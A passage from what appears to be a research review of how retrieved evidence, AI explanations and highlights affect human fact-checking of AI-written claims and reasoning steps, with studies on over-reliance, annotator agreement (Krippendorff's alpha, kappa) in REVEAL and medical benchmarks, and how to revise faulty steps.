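People who saw only the claim did little better than chance, and adding the passages raised accuracy by 14 points. This is good evidence that documents help people judge facts they don't already know.

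The passages helped much more when ChatGPT was right about a claim, raising accuracy from 61% to 79%. When it was wrong, accuracy rose only from 49% to 54%, which could easily be chance in groups this small. ChatGPT had worked from the same passages, so the passages for the claims it got wrong were probably incomplete or hard to interpret. A human check is most useful for the claims that a model gets wrong.

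Incomplete searches were part of the problem. The ten passages contained every sentence needed to verify the claim in 81.5% of cases, and at least one of those sentences in 93%. When any of the needed sentences were missing, people who saw the passages were much less accurate. The accuracy of ChatGPT's verdicts also fell, from 80.4% to 67.6%.

One participant had to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The participant found a couple of tours in the passages but nothing about eleven, and answered "true". ChatGPT had correctly explained that the evidence didn't support the number. People in this study could only answer "true" or "false", so anyone who found too little evidence had to guess, whereas REVEAL's annotators could choose "unsupported".

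Passages also made people more confident, including when they were wrong. Si and colleagues converted confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw only the claim had low confidence throughout, but those with help averaged above 0.6 even on their wrong answers. Confidence was higher with passages than with an explanation alone. An annotator's confidence after reading the passages is therefore a poor guide to whether the label is right.

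### When the AI's explanation is wrong

People judged claims about as accurately overall with ChatGPT's explanation as with the retrieved passages, and took less time, averaging 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had no help.

This is *over-reliance*, where people follow an AI system's judgement when it is wrong and do worse than they would have without it. Participants spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests they weren't noticing the difference. In their comments, they often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Their overall accuracy was 74%, lower than the 78% they could have expected by always copying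 ChatGPT's verdict.

People who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT was given a true but indirectly worded claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then gave the same places of death and burial. Readers can catch a contradiction like this without any documents, but a wrong fact in a consistent explanation is much harder to catch.

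People given both the explanation and the passages still misjudged most claims when ChatGPT was wrong. Their accuracy was 43%, compared with 35% for the explanation alone and 54% for the passages alone. Reading both took 2.7 minutes per claim. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination offers no benefit over passages alone, but their study was too small to establish this. With 16 people per group, two groups had to differ by roughly nine points to be statistically significant. The combination also had the highest estimated overall accuracy in the table, at 77%.

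The opposed explanations reduced over-reliance but also removed much of the benefit of a correct explanation. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, and fell from 87% to 73% on the others. ChatGPT could write a persuasive case for either side. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The explanation supporting the claim repeated this rank, while the one against it correctly ranked him fifth. A reader with only these two explanations couldn't tell which rank was invented.

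A larger experiment found a similar difference between explanations and sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, some right and some wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations.

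### Supplied evidence compared with people's own searches

Annotators normally have a web browser, so a group that isn't supposed to search is a weak baseline. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used a stronger baseline in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study. Everyone could search the web, and some people also received evidence that an AI system had found.

Online workers with no particular training in fact-checking judged whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from replies that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used the majority label as the correct answer.

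The AI system splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotes, writes its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers could show people any part of this output. They tested nine versions of this assistance against no assistance, with about 72 people for each. The table gives the main results for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence in its verdict was lowest.

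| What people received | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

One chart caption in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which also fits the split by verdict. The gain from search results and quotes was therefore six points, not four. The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.

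Search results and quotes were the only version that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people much less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong. Warnings in several places on the screen that the information could be misleading didn't prevent this, and neither did offering double pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

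Quotes may be safer because readers can draw their own conclusions from them. If the AI finds the right sentence on a web page but misreads it, a person who sees only the sentence can still read it correctly. For step rating, this is a good reason to show annotators the passages and hide any automatic label until they have given their own.

The evidence for the six-point gain is not very strong, though. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine versions with the same unassisted group. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low could be as high as 21%. The version with search results but no selected quotes scored 68.7%, which was not significantly different from the version with quotes, so it isn't clear how much selecting quotes contributed.

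### Giving people only the difficult sentences

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI system was right 87.7% of the time, while unassisted people averaged 75.1%. Replacing the system with people would have lowered accuracy, so Jain and colleagues gave people only the sentences on which the AI was unsure.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format, which left about 33 verdicts per sentence on average. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with it. If 20 of 33 verdicts were "accurate", the confidence was 0.61. The researchers accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 0.62. For the other 280 sentences, they used the majority vote of several people.

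| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without assistance | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with search results and quotes | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The AI was right on about 92.4% of the other 1,638 sentences. If *p* is the accuracy on the 280, the overall accuracy is therefore

0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × *p*

where 0.854 and 0.146 are the two groups' shares of the whole set. Large gains on the difficult sentences make only a small difference to the total. Raising *p* by 13 points adds about two points overall.

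The scheme works only if the AI's confidence is informative and people make somewhat different mistakes from the AI, and both conditions held here. But the researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

The comparison between 89.3% and 91.3% is a bigger problem because the unassisted judgements came from the first round of experiments, while the assisted ones came from a later round open to earlier participants. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

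The researchers' final round suggests that practice accounts for much of the benefit. By then, the average person without assistance was right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, close to the 75.1% for people with search results and quotes in the earlier round. When the researchers combined the final round's majority votes with the AI's answers, overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with search results and quotes.

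People who saw the full output (the evidence plus the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence) averaged 70.0% accuracy on the difficult sentences, significantly below the 74.1% for those with no assistance.

The most likely explanation is that people with practice had become good at finding evidence themselves, so supplying it may help newcomers most. This matters for projects like REVEAL, whose small group of annotators had plenty of time to improve. Researchers may still want to give everyone the same passages so that they know what each label was based on, but this may not make experienced annotators more accurate.

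### Highlights in a text people already have

Researchers can also mark the relevant parts of a document the annotator already has, instead of supplying new evidence. Krishna and colleagues tested this on summaries of roughly 5,000-word science-fiction stories. They put a wrong name or a negation into 50 short pieces of summary and mixed these with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators compared each piece with the story with no highlights, with up to five sentences highlighted by a program, or with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

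| Highlights in the story | Accuracy | Median time per piece | Median time, first five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Chosen by a program | 92% | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Highlights made no real difference to accuracy, although accuracy of 93% left little room for improvement. They saved a lot of time on the first few pieces, but this advantage disappeared as people got to know the story.

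In a separate test, the program placed the right sentence among its top three only 61% of the time. But highlights chosen by hand didn't improve accuracy either, so a better program might not have helped much.

Krishna and colleagues conclude that highlights are useful mainly when a summary is mostly correct or copies the source almost word for word. They base this on a questionnaire given to five annotators, not on the timed test. Four of the five found highlights useful only sometimes. Several explained that highlights could help them confirm a correct statement quickly but were of little use for a wrong one, because no sentence in the story supported it. They then had to search the whole story before marking the statement as wrong.

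The same difficulty arises when annotators rate steps. A single passage can show that a step is supported, but an annotator who concludes that nothing supports it has to trust that the search was thorough.

Highlights can also hide mistakes. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models write step-by-step solutions with coloured marks linking facts in the solution to facts in the question. They then asked 63 students whether the answers were right. The questions were about arithmetic or a short text, and half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the colours, and the others saw the same solutions without them.

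| What students saw | Average time | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 47.3 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| No highlights | 62.4 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |

Students were faster with highlights and accepted more of the right answers, but they also accepted many more of the wrong ones. One question was how many field goals the American football player Garrett Hartley kicked in the fourth quarter. The text described three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two", and students who saw the highlights accepted that answer.

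The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers recorded a response as a rejection if the student took more than two minutes. This rule marked slow students as correct when the answer was wrong and as incorrect when it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so the rule may have exaggerated both differences. But it can't have affected students who answered in time, so the highlights may well have misled some of them.

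Whether highlights improve overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If *M* is the share of right answers, the reader's expected accuracy is

*M* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *M*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Given the figures in the table, highlights improve accuracy only when *M* is above about 75%. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were right more often than that, so they estimate that highlights would improve accuracy by about three points on average.

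That calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. Someone who rates steps to find false statements should care more about the last column. Out of 20 wrong answers, readers with highlights would catch about 11 and readers without them about 14.

### What "easier" means

The claim that evidence makes checking easier could mean that checking takes less time, that it takes less effort, or that people can check facts they otherwise couldn't. The experiments best support the third meaning.

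None of the studies showed that supplied passages save time. In the study by Si and colleagues, people took two and a half times as long with ten passages as with an AI explanation, and the time they spent on the passages was barely correlated with their accuracy. Jain and colleagues found that people were slower with every form of assistance than without any, even though it could have saved them some searching. Search results without selected quotes slowed them down most. The researchers suggest that people may have been reading this material carefully and following the links. Extra time isn't necessarily bad if it goes into better checking, but a project that adds passages should budget for more hours.

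Highlights did save time in some cases, but they only point to information that people already have.

Mental effort is harder to measure, and none of these experiments measured it well. Zhou and colleagues used response time as a proxy for it when they tested ways of displaying mathematical solutions. Time is a weak proxy because someone who answers in 50 seconds may have worked harder than someone who takes 70.

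The right kind of evidence could plausibly reduce effort. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that most of the work of checking an AI-written research report is tracing which passage supports which sentence, not reading. They propose measuring this effort directly but don't report an experiment. If they are right, three paragraphs matched to one step should be easier to use than a long list of documents for a whole explanation.

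The remaining sense matters most for claims that an annotator can't check by reasoning alone, such as GPT-3's about Soylent. The rise from 59% to 73% in the first experiment shows that passages can make up for missing knowledge. But the people in that experiment weren't supposed to search, and for people who could, the gain was smaller and disappeared after practice.

### From single claims to steps

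Most of these experiments used separate claims or sentences, not the steps of an explanation. The sentences from Gemini's replies are the closest to such steps, because people saw each one within the full reply. A typical sentence was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", which makes sense only after an earlier sentence about phosphorus and nitrogen. But these replies weren't generally arguments in which one sentence had to follow from another, so the results don't show whether evidence helps people notice a bad inference like the one about harbor seals.

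People who rate steps may also over-rely on the model more than these experiments suggest. CoTEVer's annotators always see the model's explanation along with the documents. They are therefore similar to the group that saw both passages and an AI explanation, and that group was right only 43% of the time when the AI was wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because CoTEVer's annotators are judging the explanation, which may make them more suspicious of it. REVEAL's annotators judge support by comparing one step at a time with a paragraph, so the rest of the explanation is less likely to persuade them. This could be an advantage of REVEAL's procedure, but no experiment has tested it.

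Different answer options could also change the results. Jain and colleagues let people mark a sentence "unsupported" but counted this as "inaccurate" when calculating accuracy, while REVEAL keeps unsupported steps separate from contradicted ones.

The time people save by getting to know a document may not carry over to REVEAL. In the test with stories, people judged many statements against one source and soon needed no highlights. REVEAL runs a new search for every step, so its annotators often see unfamiliar paragraphs. The large amount of time saved on the first few pieces of summary may be a better guide for them than the overall times.

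False steps might also be rarer in practice than in these tests. Half of the claims in the first experiment were false, so people had good reason to stay alert. Someone who has just read 50 sound steps in a row may check the next one less carefully, with or without a passage.

A project can measure whether evidence helps its own annotators. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a study in which specialists with doctoral-level knowledge checked claims in AI-written research reports. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others. These made up a quarter of the claims the specialists judged, and four-fifths of them were unsupported. A step-rating project could hide steps with known answers in the same way, using a more realistic share of false ones, and show the evidence passages for a random half of these steps. This would test whether the passages make its annotators more accurate,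 and the time records would show how much time the passages add or save.

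## How far annotators agree

Steps with known answers, hidden among the others, are a good test of annotators, but most steps have no known answer. Researchers therefore have several people label the same steps and measure how much they agree. If retrieved evidence makes ratings more reliable, people who read the same passages should agree more than people who judge from memory.

### How Krippendorff's alpha works

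Two people who guess will still match on some steps. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by comparing the annotators' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, the average distance between two annotators' scores for the same step. *D*ₑ is the expected disagreement, the average distance between any two scores in the data, regardless of step. If annotators agree perfectly, *D*ₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. Alpha is 0 if two scores for the same step differ as much, on average, as two scores picked at random, and negative if they differ more.

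The researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between two scores. For scores from 1 to 5, a common choice is the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. In this invented example, annotators A and B score five steps, first without evidence and then with it.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without evidence, A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
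| Without evidence, B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| With evidence, A | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| With evidence, B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Without evidence, the squared differences are 4, 1, 4, 1 and 1, so *D*ₒ is 11/5, or 2.2. The ten scores form 45 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 89, so *D*ₑ is 89/45, or about 1.98. Alpha is 1 − 2.2/1.98, or about −0.11, which means agreement is slightly worse than chance.

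With evidence, A and B differ by one point on two steps, so *D*ₒ falls to 2/5, or 0.4. The squared differences for the 45 pairs now add up to 264, so *D*ₑ is about 5.87 and alpha is about 0.93.

Alpha would be much lower if the researcher counted only exact matches. The distance is then 0 for identical scores and 1 for any others, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. With evidence, *D*ₒ is still 0.4, because A and B differ on two of the five steps. But 36 of the 45 pairs contain different scores, so *D*ₑ is 0.8 and alpha is only 0.50. Exact matching suits labels with no natural order, but for star ratings it ignores that the two annotators nearly agree.

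The rise in alpha from −0.11 to 0.93 also has two causes. The annotators gave scores closer to each other's, and they used more of the scale, which almost tripled the expected disagreement. The smaller differences alone would have raised alpha to 0.80, and the wider spread alone to about 0.62.

Suppose instead that all five steps were good, and the annotators gave them 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 5. They would again differ by one point on two steps, but alpha would be 0.25. The low value makes sense if the scores are meant to tell better steps from worse ones, because scores this similar can't do that reliably. But a collection of mostly sound steps can therefore have a lower alpha than a mixed one, even if the annotators are equally careful. A fair test of the effect of evidence would use the same steps in both conditions and report *D*ₒ as well as alpha.

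### What REVEAL's annotators disagreed about

For REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical steps, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The annotators saw the passage when they judged factual steps, so sharing the evidence did not ensure agreement.

The two figures are almost equal, but they probably reflect very different levels of raw agreement. Most logical steps were correct, so two annotators would often agree on them by chance. Judging from how common each final label was, two annotators probably gave the same label to about two-thirds of factual steps and to between 85% and 90% of logical ones. These estimates are rough because individual annotators may have used the labels in different proportions from those in the final labels.

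REVEAL puts 18% of its explanations in a separate file of unclear cases because each has at least one step on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed. For example, two might rate a step "partially supported", two "contradicted" and one "fully supported". Only 251 steps, about 6% of the total, caused these exclusions.

Requiring three of five annotators to choose the same label is a weak test of agreement. If five people chose among REVEAL's four support labels at random, at least three would match 41% of the time. Annotators could judge a logical step only as correct or incorrect, so at least three had to agree whenever all five answered, and a three-to-two split counted as agreement. The 52 disputed logical steps could therefore have failed the test only because some annotators gave no verdict, perhaps because they had classified the step as factual.

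Jacovi and colleagues read the labels and written comments for each disputed step and sorted the likely causes of disagreement. A step could have several causes, and the table shows the main ones.

| Cause | Factual steps (199) | Logical steps (52) |
|---|---|---|
| How much general knowledge to assume | 25.6% | 15.4% |
| What the labels mean | 23.6% | – |
| Specialized knowledge | 13.1% | 7.7% |
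| Wording that is too definite | 13.1% | – |
| Unclear reference | 12.6% | 30.8% |
| Averages and ranges | 10.1% | – |
| Calculation or units | – | 42.3% |
| Bad inference in an earlier step | 0.5% | 28.8% |
| Whether the step is relevant | – | 23.1% |

Annotators disagreed about factual steps most often over how much background knowledge a reader may add to the passage. Some assumed that a civil war happens within one country, while others did not. A passage stating that harbor seals winter in the Chesapeake Bay could cause the same dispute over the step "Harbor seals live on the east coast of the United States". An annotator who knows where the bay is would probably say the passage supports the step, but one who takes "strictly according to the given source" literally might say it does not.

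Clearer instructions could settle some of these disputes, as Jacovi and colleagues suggest. A project could allow facts that any adult in the country is likely to know, and require a passage for everything else. People would still disagree about which facts those are, but a list of examples would help.

A disagreement about the logic of one step can also cause disagreement about the next. REVEAL doesn't define correctness for logical steps that follow a logical error, so two annotators who disagree about whether the third step contains a logical error may also disagree about how to treat the fourth, even if they read the fourth step the same way.

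### Support and factuality in medicine

Medical studies provide more evidence about which questions people answer consistently. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), eighteen medical experts assessed answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama model to 200 questions from patients and medical exam practice. Both models answered with and without retrieved passages. To measure agreement, the researchers had two experts independently label a sample of the items for each task and calculated alpha from exact matches.

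| Question | Items | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which retrieved passage does the model's citation refer to? | 416 | 0.926 | 0.906–0.944 |
| Does the passage support this statement from the reference answer? | 1,280 | 0.757 | 0.638–0.852 |
| Does the model's answer cover this statement from the reference answer? | 328 | 0.742 | 0.666–0.812 |
| Is this statement by the model correct? | 972 | 0.512 | 0.372–0.636 |

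The gap between 0.757 for support and 0.512 for factuality may not mean that experts agree better about support than about truth, because the two tasks differed in other ways. The experts judged support for essential statements taken from reference answers, but judged factuality for statements the models had written. The researchers also merged "support" and "partial support" before calculating the first figure, so disagreements between those two labels did not count. Nine experts judged the passages, and the other nine, all medical residents or clinical fellows, judged the models' answers.

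The third row allows a better comparison, because the same nine doctors judged both factuality and whether answers covered the reference statements. Their alpha was 0.742 for coverage, compared with 0.512 for factuality, so the change of annotators can't explain the whole gap. Comparing two pieces of text seems to produce more consistent labels than deciding whether a medical statement is true. Kim and colleagues suggest that factuality judgements vary with each clinician's knowledge and experience. Merging labels may still account for part of the difference, since the researchers merged them for coverage too.

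Kim and colleagues argue that their comparisons between models are reliable despite moderate agreement on factuality, because one annotator judged all the answers to a given question. This helps with differences in strictness, since a strict doctor is strict with every model, but it doesn't remove individual mistakes. If a doctor has a false belief about a drug, it will raise or lower the scores of only the models that mention the drug. Such mistakes could matter, because the largest factuality difference they emphasize between answers with and without retrieval was about six percentage points.

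The alpha of 0.757 is also much higher than REVEAL's 0.49, although both measure agreement on whether a passage supports a statement. Medical training may have helped, but REVEAL kept its four labels separate, and disputes over what those labels meant were common, so the two figures can't show that doctors are more consistent than REVEAL's annotators.

### Finding the evidence and applying it

The medical results so far suggest that annotators agree less when a task requires more judgement. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, because the same three senior physicians judged several kinds of criteria for the same answers. Each case was a real laboratory report with little background, and the model had to work out what was wrong and what to do next. Other physicians had written the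 criteria and linked the medical claims in them to passages in guidelines and similar sources.

The three physicians decided whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 cases met each of 1,296 criteria. One case concerned the risk of liver scarring in someone with fatty liver disease. The *evidence matching* criteria required an answer to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it, while the *evidence application* criteria required it to use the rule correctly for the patient. A physician can often see from the wording whether an answer names a guideline, but judging whether it applies the guideline correctly takes more thought.

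The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided whenever those two disagreed. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

| Physician | Evidence matching | Evidence application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.62 |

All three had a lower kappa for application. This is fairly good evidence that annotators can disagree about what a source implies for a particular case even when the source is clear. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model met few of the matching criteria, so a few changed labels could noticeably change those figures. Average kappa was 0.62 for recommendations for further treatment or tests, almost as low as for application, and 0.92 for calculations.

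These physicians judged a whole answer against a criterion rather than one step against one passage, but the difference between matching and application resembles REVEAL's division between facts and logic. For example, an annotator who confirms that harbor seals live in the Pacific may still have to decide what this implies about Washington.

### Looking for errors that someone has planted

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to step rating in *MedPRMBench*. They used language models to insert errors, such as an invented test result or a missed allergy, into step-by-step explanations for medical questions. Physicians then reviewed the proposed error labels. For 1,000 of the explanations, two physicians worked independently, and they agreed on whether a step was faulty for 84.7% of 5,763 steps (kappa 0.691, 95% confidence interval 0.669 to 0.713).

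However, both physicians saw the same labels proposed by the system. If a physician accepted a proposal, it became that physician's answer, so two people who approved everything without reading it would have agreed perfectly. The physicians did change some labels, since they disagreed on 15% of steps. But starting from the same labels probably raised kappa, and two physicians who had to find the errors on their own might have agreed less.

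A simpler comparison produced a higher kappa. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can back their medical claims with exact quotes. Two people independently labelled 70 claims as fully supported, partially supported or neither, and agreed on 64, for a kappa of 0.853. They only had to compare each claim with the quotes attached to it. Both had also co-written the paper and knew well what the labels were supposed to mean, so new annotators might agree less often.

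The choice of claims could also have affected the result. Zhang and colleagues selected 30 claims that an automatic rater had labelled fully supported, 30 it had labelled partially supported and 10 in neither group. In the full data, fewer than 2% of the claims with genuine quotes were in this third group. Oversampling it probably did not raise kappa much, since the annotators agreed on 58 of the 61 claims that neither of them put there.

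### Automatic raters compared with people

Researchers often justify an automatic rater by showing that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In the study of quotes, the automatic rater, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, roughly met this standard on a small sample. Its kappa was 0.858 with one annotator and 0.810 with the other.

A different rating model could give noticeably different results on the same claims. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with genuine quotes, DeepSeek's rater rated 37.8% as fully supported by their quotes, compared with 38.9% for GPT-5 mini and 29.6% for Grok 4.3. Across all fourteen models' claims, Grok 4.3's kappa with DeepSeek's rater was 0.647. Good agreement between one automatic rater and two people is therefore a reason to trust that rater on similar claims, but not automatic raters in general.

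Zhao and colleagues compared their automatic grader with the majority vote of three physicians. The grader's kappa was 0.86, while the physicians averaged 0.81 against their colleagues' votes. The grader also scored higher than the average physician on matching and applying evidence. The researchers warn against treating this as an advantage for automatic grading, since the right answer was often ambiguous and few matching criteria were met. A grader can also agree closely with the majority because it shares the majority's habits. The physicians were better at detecting dangerous errors. The test covered answers from only one model.

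MedPRMBench gives less reassuring results. Zheng and colleagues scored automatic raters by averaging F1 for faulty steps and F1 for correct steps. They prompted 20 models, including some built for medicine, to find errors, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 75.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on MedPRMBench examples reached 86.6% but caught only 53.4% of the steps that skipped a necessary check or condition.

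These scores can't be compared with the physicians' 84.7% agreement. That figure is how often two physicians' first opinions matched, whereas the researchers scored the models against final labels that had gone through further checks.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

If two annotators each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on 100%, but each will still be right on only 90%. High agreement is good evidence of accuracy only when annotators have separate reasons for their answers.

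Giving annotators the same passage makes some shared mistakes more likely. Kim and colleagues describe a patient whose level of prolactin, a hormone, was 28 ng/mL. GPT-4o treated this level as normal without retrieval but called it abnormal with retrieval, apparently because a passage gave 25 as the upper limit, although that limit didn't fit the patient's situation. Two annotators who had only that passage might both wrongly mark "The patient's prolactin is too high" as correct.

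In REVEAL's scheme, "fully supported" would still be the right label for that step, but the label wouldn't prove that the step was true. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a source may also be outdated, so a fully supported claim can be clinically wrong.

High agreement can also mislead. Jacovi and colleagues rechecked 40 steps that most of REVEAL's annotators had labeled "unsupported" and found that about half were true.

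A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when the same poor passages mislead all five. A project could test for this by giving some annotators passages from a separate search. If their labels differ from everyone else's, part of the original agreement came from the choice of passages.

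None of these studies measured agreement on the same steps with and without evidence, so they don't show how much the evidence itself contributes to agreement. They do make it plausible that people agree more when they can check a statement against a text. The accuracy experiments better indicate whether the labels are right.

### Training, comments and expertise

REVEAL's team ran three pilot rounds to choose and train annotators and to improve the task, then discarded the pilot labels. Kim and colleagues gave their experts written guidelines with an example of each level of support, and held meetings to clear up ambiguities before the work began.

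Training like this should help most when people disagree about what a label means. If nobody has explained whether 140 km is close enough to 139 km, annotators will make up their own rules, and a meeting can replace these with a shared rule. But a shared rule raises agreement even if it is bad. If the trainer teaches everyone to treat missing evidence as proof that a step is false, alpha may rise while accuracy falls. Alpha can also rise because researchers use the pilot to dismiss annotators who disagree with the others, even though some of those dismissed may have been right.

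Annotators can choose the same label for different reasons, and written comments help researchers notice this. Two people may both choose "unsupported", one because the passage is about the wrong person and the other because it gives the wrong year. In that case, one of them has probably misread something. REVEAL's team used its annotators' justifications to monitor the work and give feedback. The justifications also made it possible to sort the disputes by cause afterwards.

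Jacovi and colleagues report that annotating a step took 300 to 600 seconds. If that is the time for one annotation, five annotations of each of REVEAL's 4,207 steps took roughly 1,750 to 3,500 hours. Requiring comments only during training and for disputed steps would take less time.

Experts are worth paying for when annotators disagree because they lack knowledge of the subject. About 13% of REVEAL's disputed factual steps involved specialized knowledge, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators who know the relevant subject, such as sports or science. But experts can't resolve an unclear label, and they may have more to disagree about because they bring different experience to the same case. The physicians whose kappa was only 0.62 on applying evidence were all chief physicians.

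### Settling disputes and keeping them

Most uses of the data require one label per step, so projects need a way to settle disputes. REVEAL takes the majority label and sets aside cases without a majority. Zhao and colleagues used a fourth physician when two people disagreed and a reference label was needed. A new judge is most useful when they read the passage before seeing the earlier labels, since otherwise they may just follow one of them.

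In MedPRMBench, one physician reviewed each explanation and another usually checked the result, but no third physician settled disputes. The researchers kept a physician's corrections only if at least two of three language models supported them. They discarded 1,600 of 14,982 candidates, about 11%, because the corrections failed this vote.

The vote may have caught careless corrections. But it also allowed the models' votes to overrule the doctors, which could have removed errors that doctors notice and models miss. Those errors are some of the most useful cases for testing automatic raters, so MedPRMBench may make the models look better than they are.

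When a model was trained on data that the physicians had not reviewed, the share of faulty steps it caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of sound explanations in which it raised a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. The test labels had gone through the same review, so some of the review's benefit may have come from the model learning the reviewers' conventions.

Whichever procedure a project uses, it should measure agreement before settling any disputes, as Zheng and colleagues did, because discussing or correcting labels removes most of the disagreement.

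A dataset should also keep the original labels. REVEAL's release includes all five labels for each judgement, with an anonymous identifier for each annotator. Researchers who need very reliable labels can keep only the steps on which at least four annotators agreed, and those studying disagreement can check whether one annotator was stricter than the rest. MedPRMBench's release includes the physicians' first answers, the later corrections, the models' votes and the reason for each exclusion, so other researchers can undo the veto.

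A majority label doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. Three votes for "fully supported" and two for "partially supported" give the same final label as five votes for "fully supported", but the step with the split vote probably contains a detail that someone should look at again. A clearer rule can settle a dispute about what a label means. If the annotators have understood the rule and still read the passage differently, the split may be the most accurate record of what the passage establishes.

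## Correcting faulty steps

After rating a step, CoTEVer's annotators can also repair it, and researchers can later use the corrected explanation to train models.

### When to revise and what to change

Kim and colleagues don't set a score below which a step needs revising, so annotators decide for themselves. A fixed rule, such as revising every step with two stars or fewer, would be easier to apply consistently. REVEAL's labels would also suggest what kind of repair to make:

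| Problem with the step | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The passage contradicts it | Replace the wrong detail with the one in the passage |
| The passage partially supports it | Find support for the remaining detail, or delete it |
| The passage doesn't support it | Search again before changing anything, because the step may be true |
| The inference is wrong | Rewrite the inference, which may not require a passage |

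*ExpertQA* (2023), a collection of expert questions with answers that cite sources, has stricter instructions than CoTEVer. Annotators edit both a claim and its evidence until the claim is factually correct and the references support it. They then revise the whole answer to fit the changed claims. When the evidence supports only part of a claim, they write a sentence naming the unsupported phrase and explaining the problem.

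CoTEVer's annotators can also correct the final answer, and a revised explanation may have more or fewer steps than the original. Kim and colleagues propose pairing each revised step with the document ticked for the original step of the same number, so if an annotator inserts a new second step, every later step moves down by one and gets the wrong document. Storing a link from each revised step to the step it replaces, and to its own evidence, would prevent this.

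### The crustaceans, revised

Kim and colleagues print GPT-3's explanation and the retrieved passages for the question of whether all crustaceans live in the ocean, but no corrected text. The last column below is therefore only an example of what an annotator could write.

| GPT-3's step | What the passages add | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Crustaceans include crabs, lobsters and shrimp. | Nothing | No change |
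| Crabs live in the ocean. | Crabs also live in fresh water, and some live on land | Crabs live in the ocean, in fresh water and on land. |
| Lobsters live in the ocean. | Nothing | No change |
| Shrimp live in the ocean. | Shrimp also live in freshwater lakes and streams | Shrimp live in the ocean and in fresh water. |
| All three live in the ocean, so all crustaceans do. | Nothing further | Some crabs live on land, so not all crustaceans live in the ocean. |

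The final answer changes from yes to no. GPT-3 considered only three kinds of crustacean, but that no longer matters because one exception shows that not all crustaceans live in the ocean.

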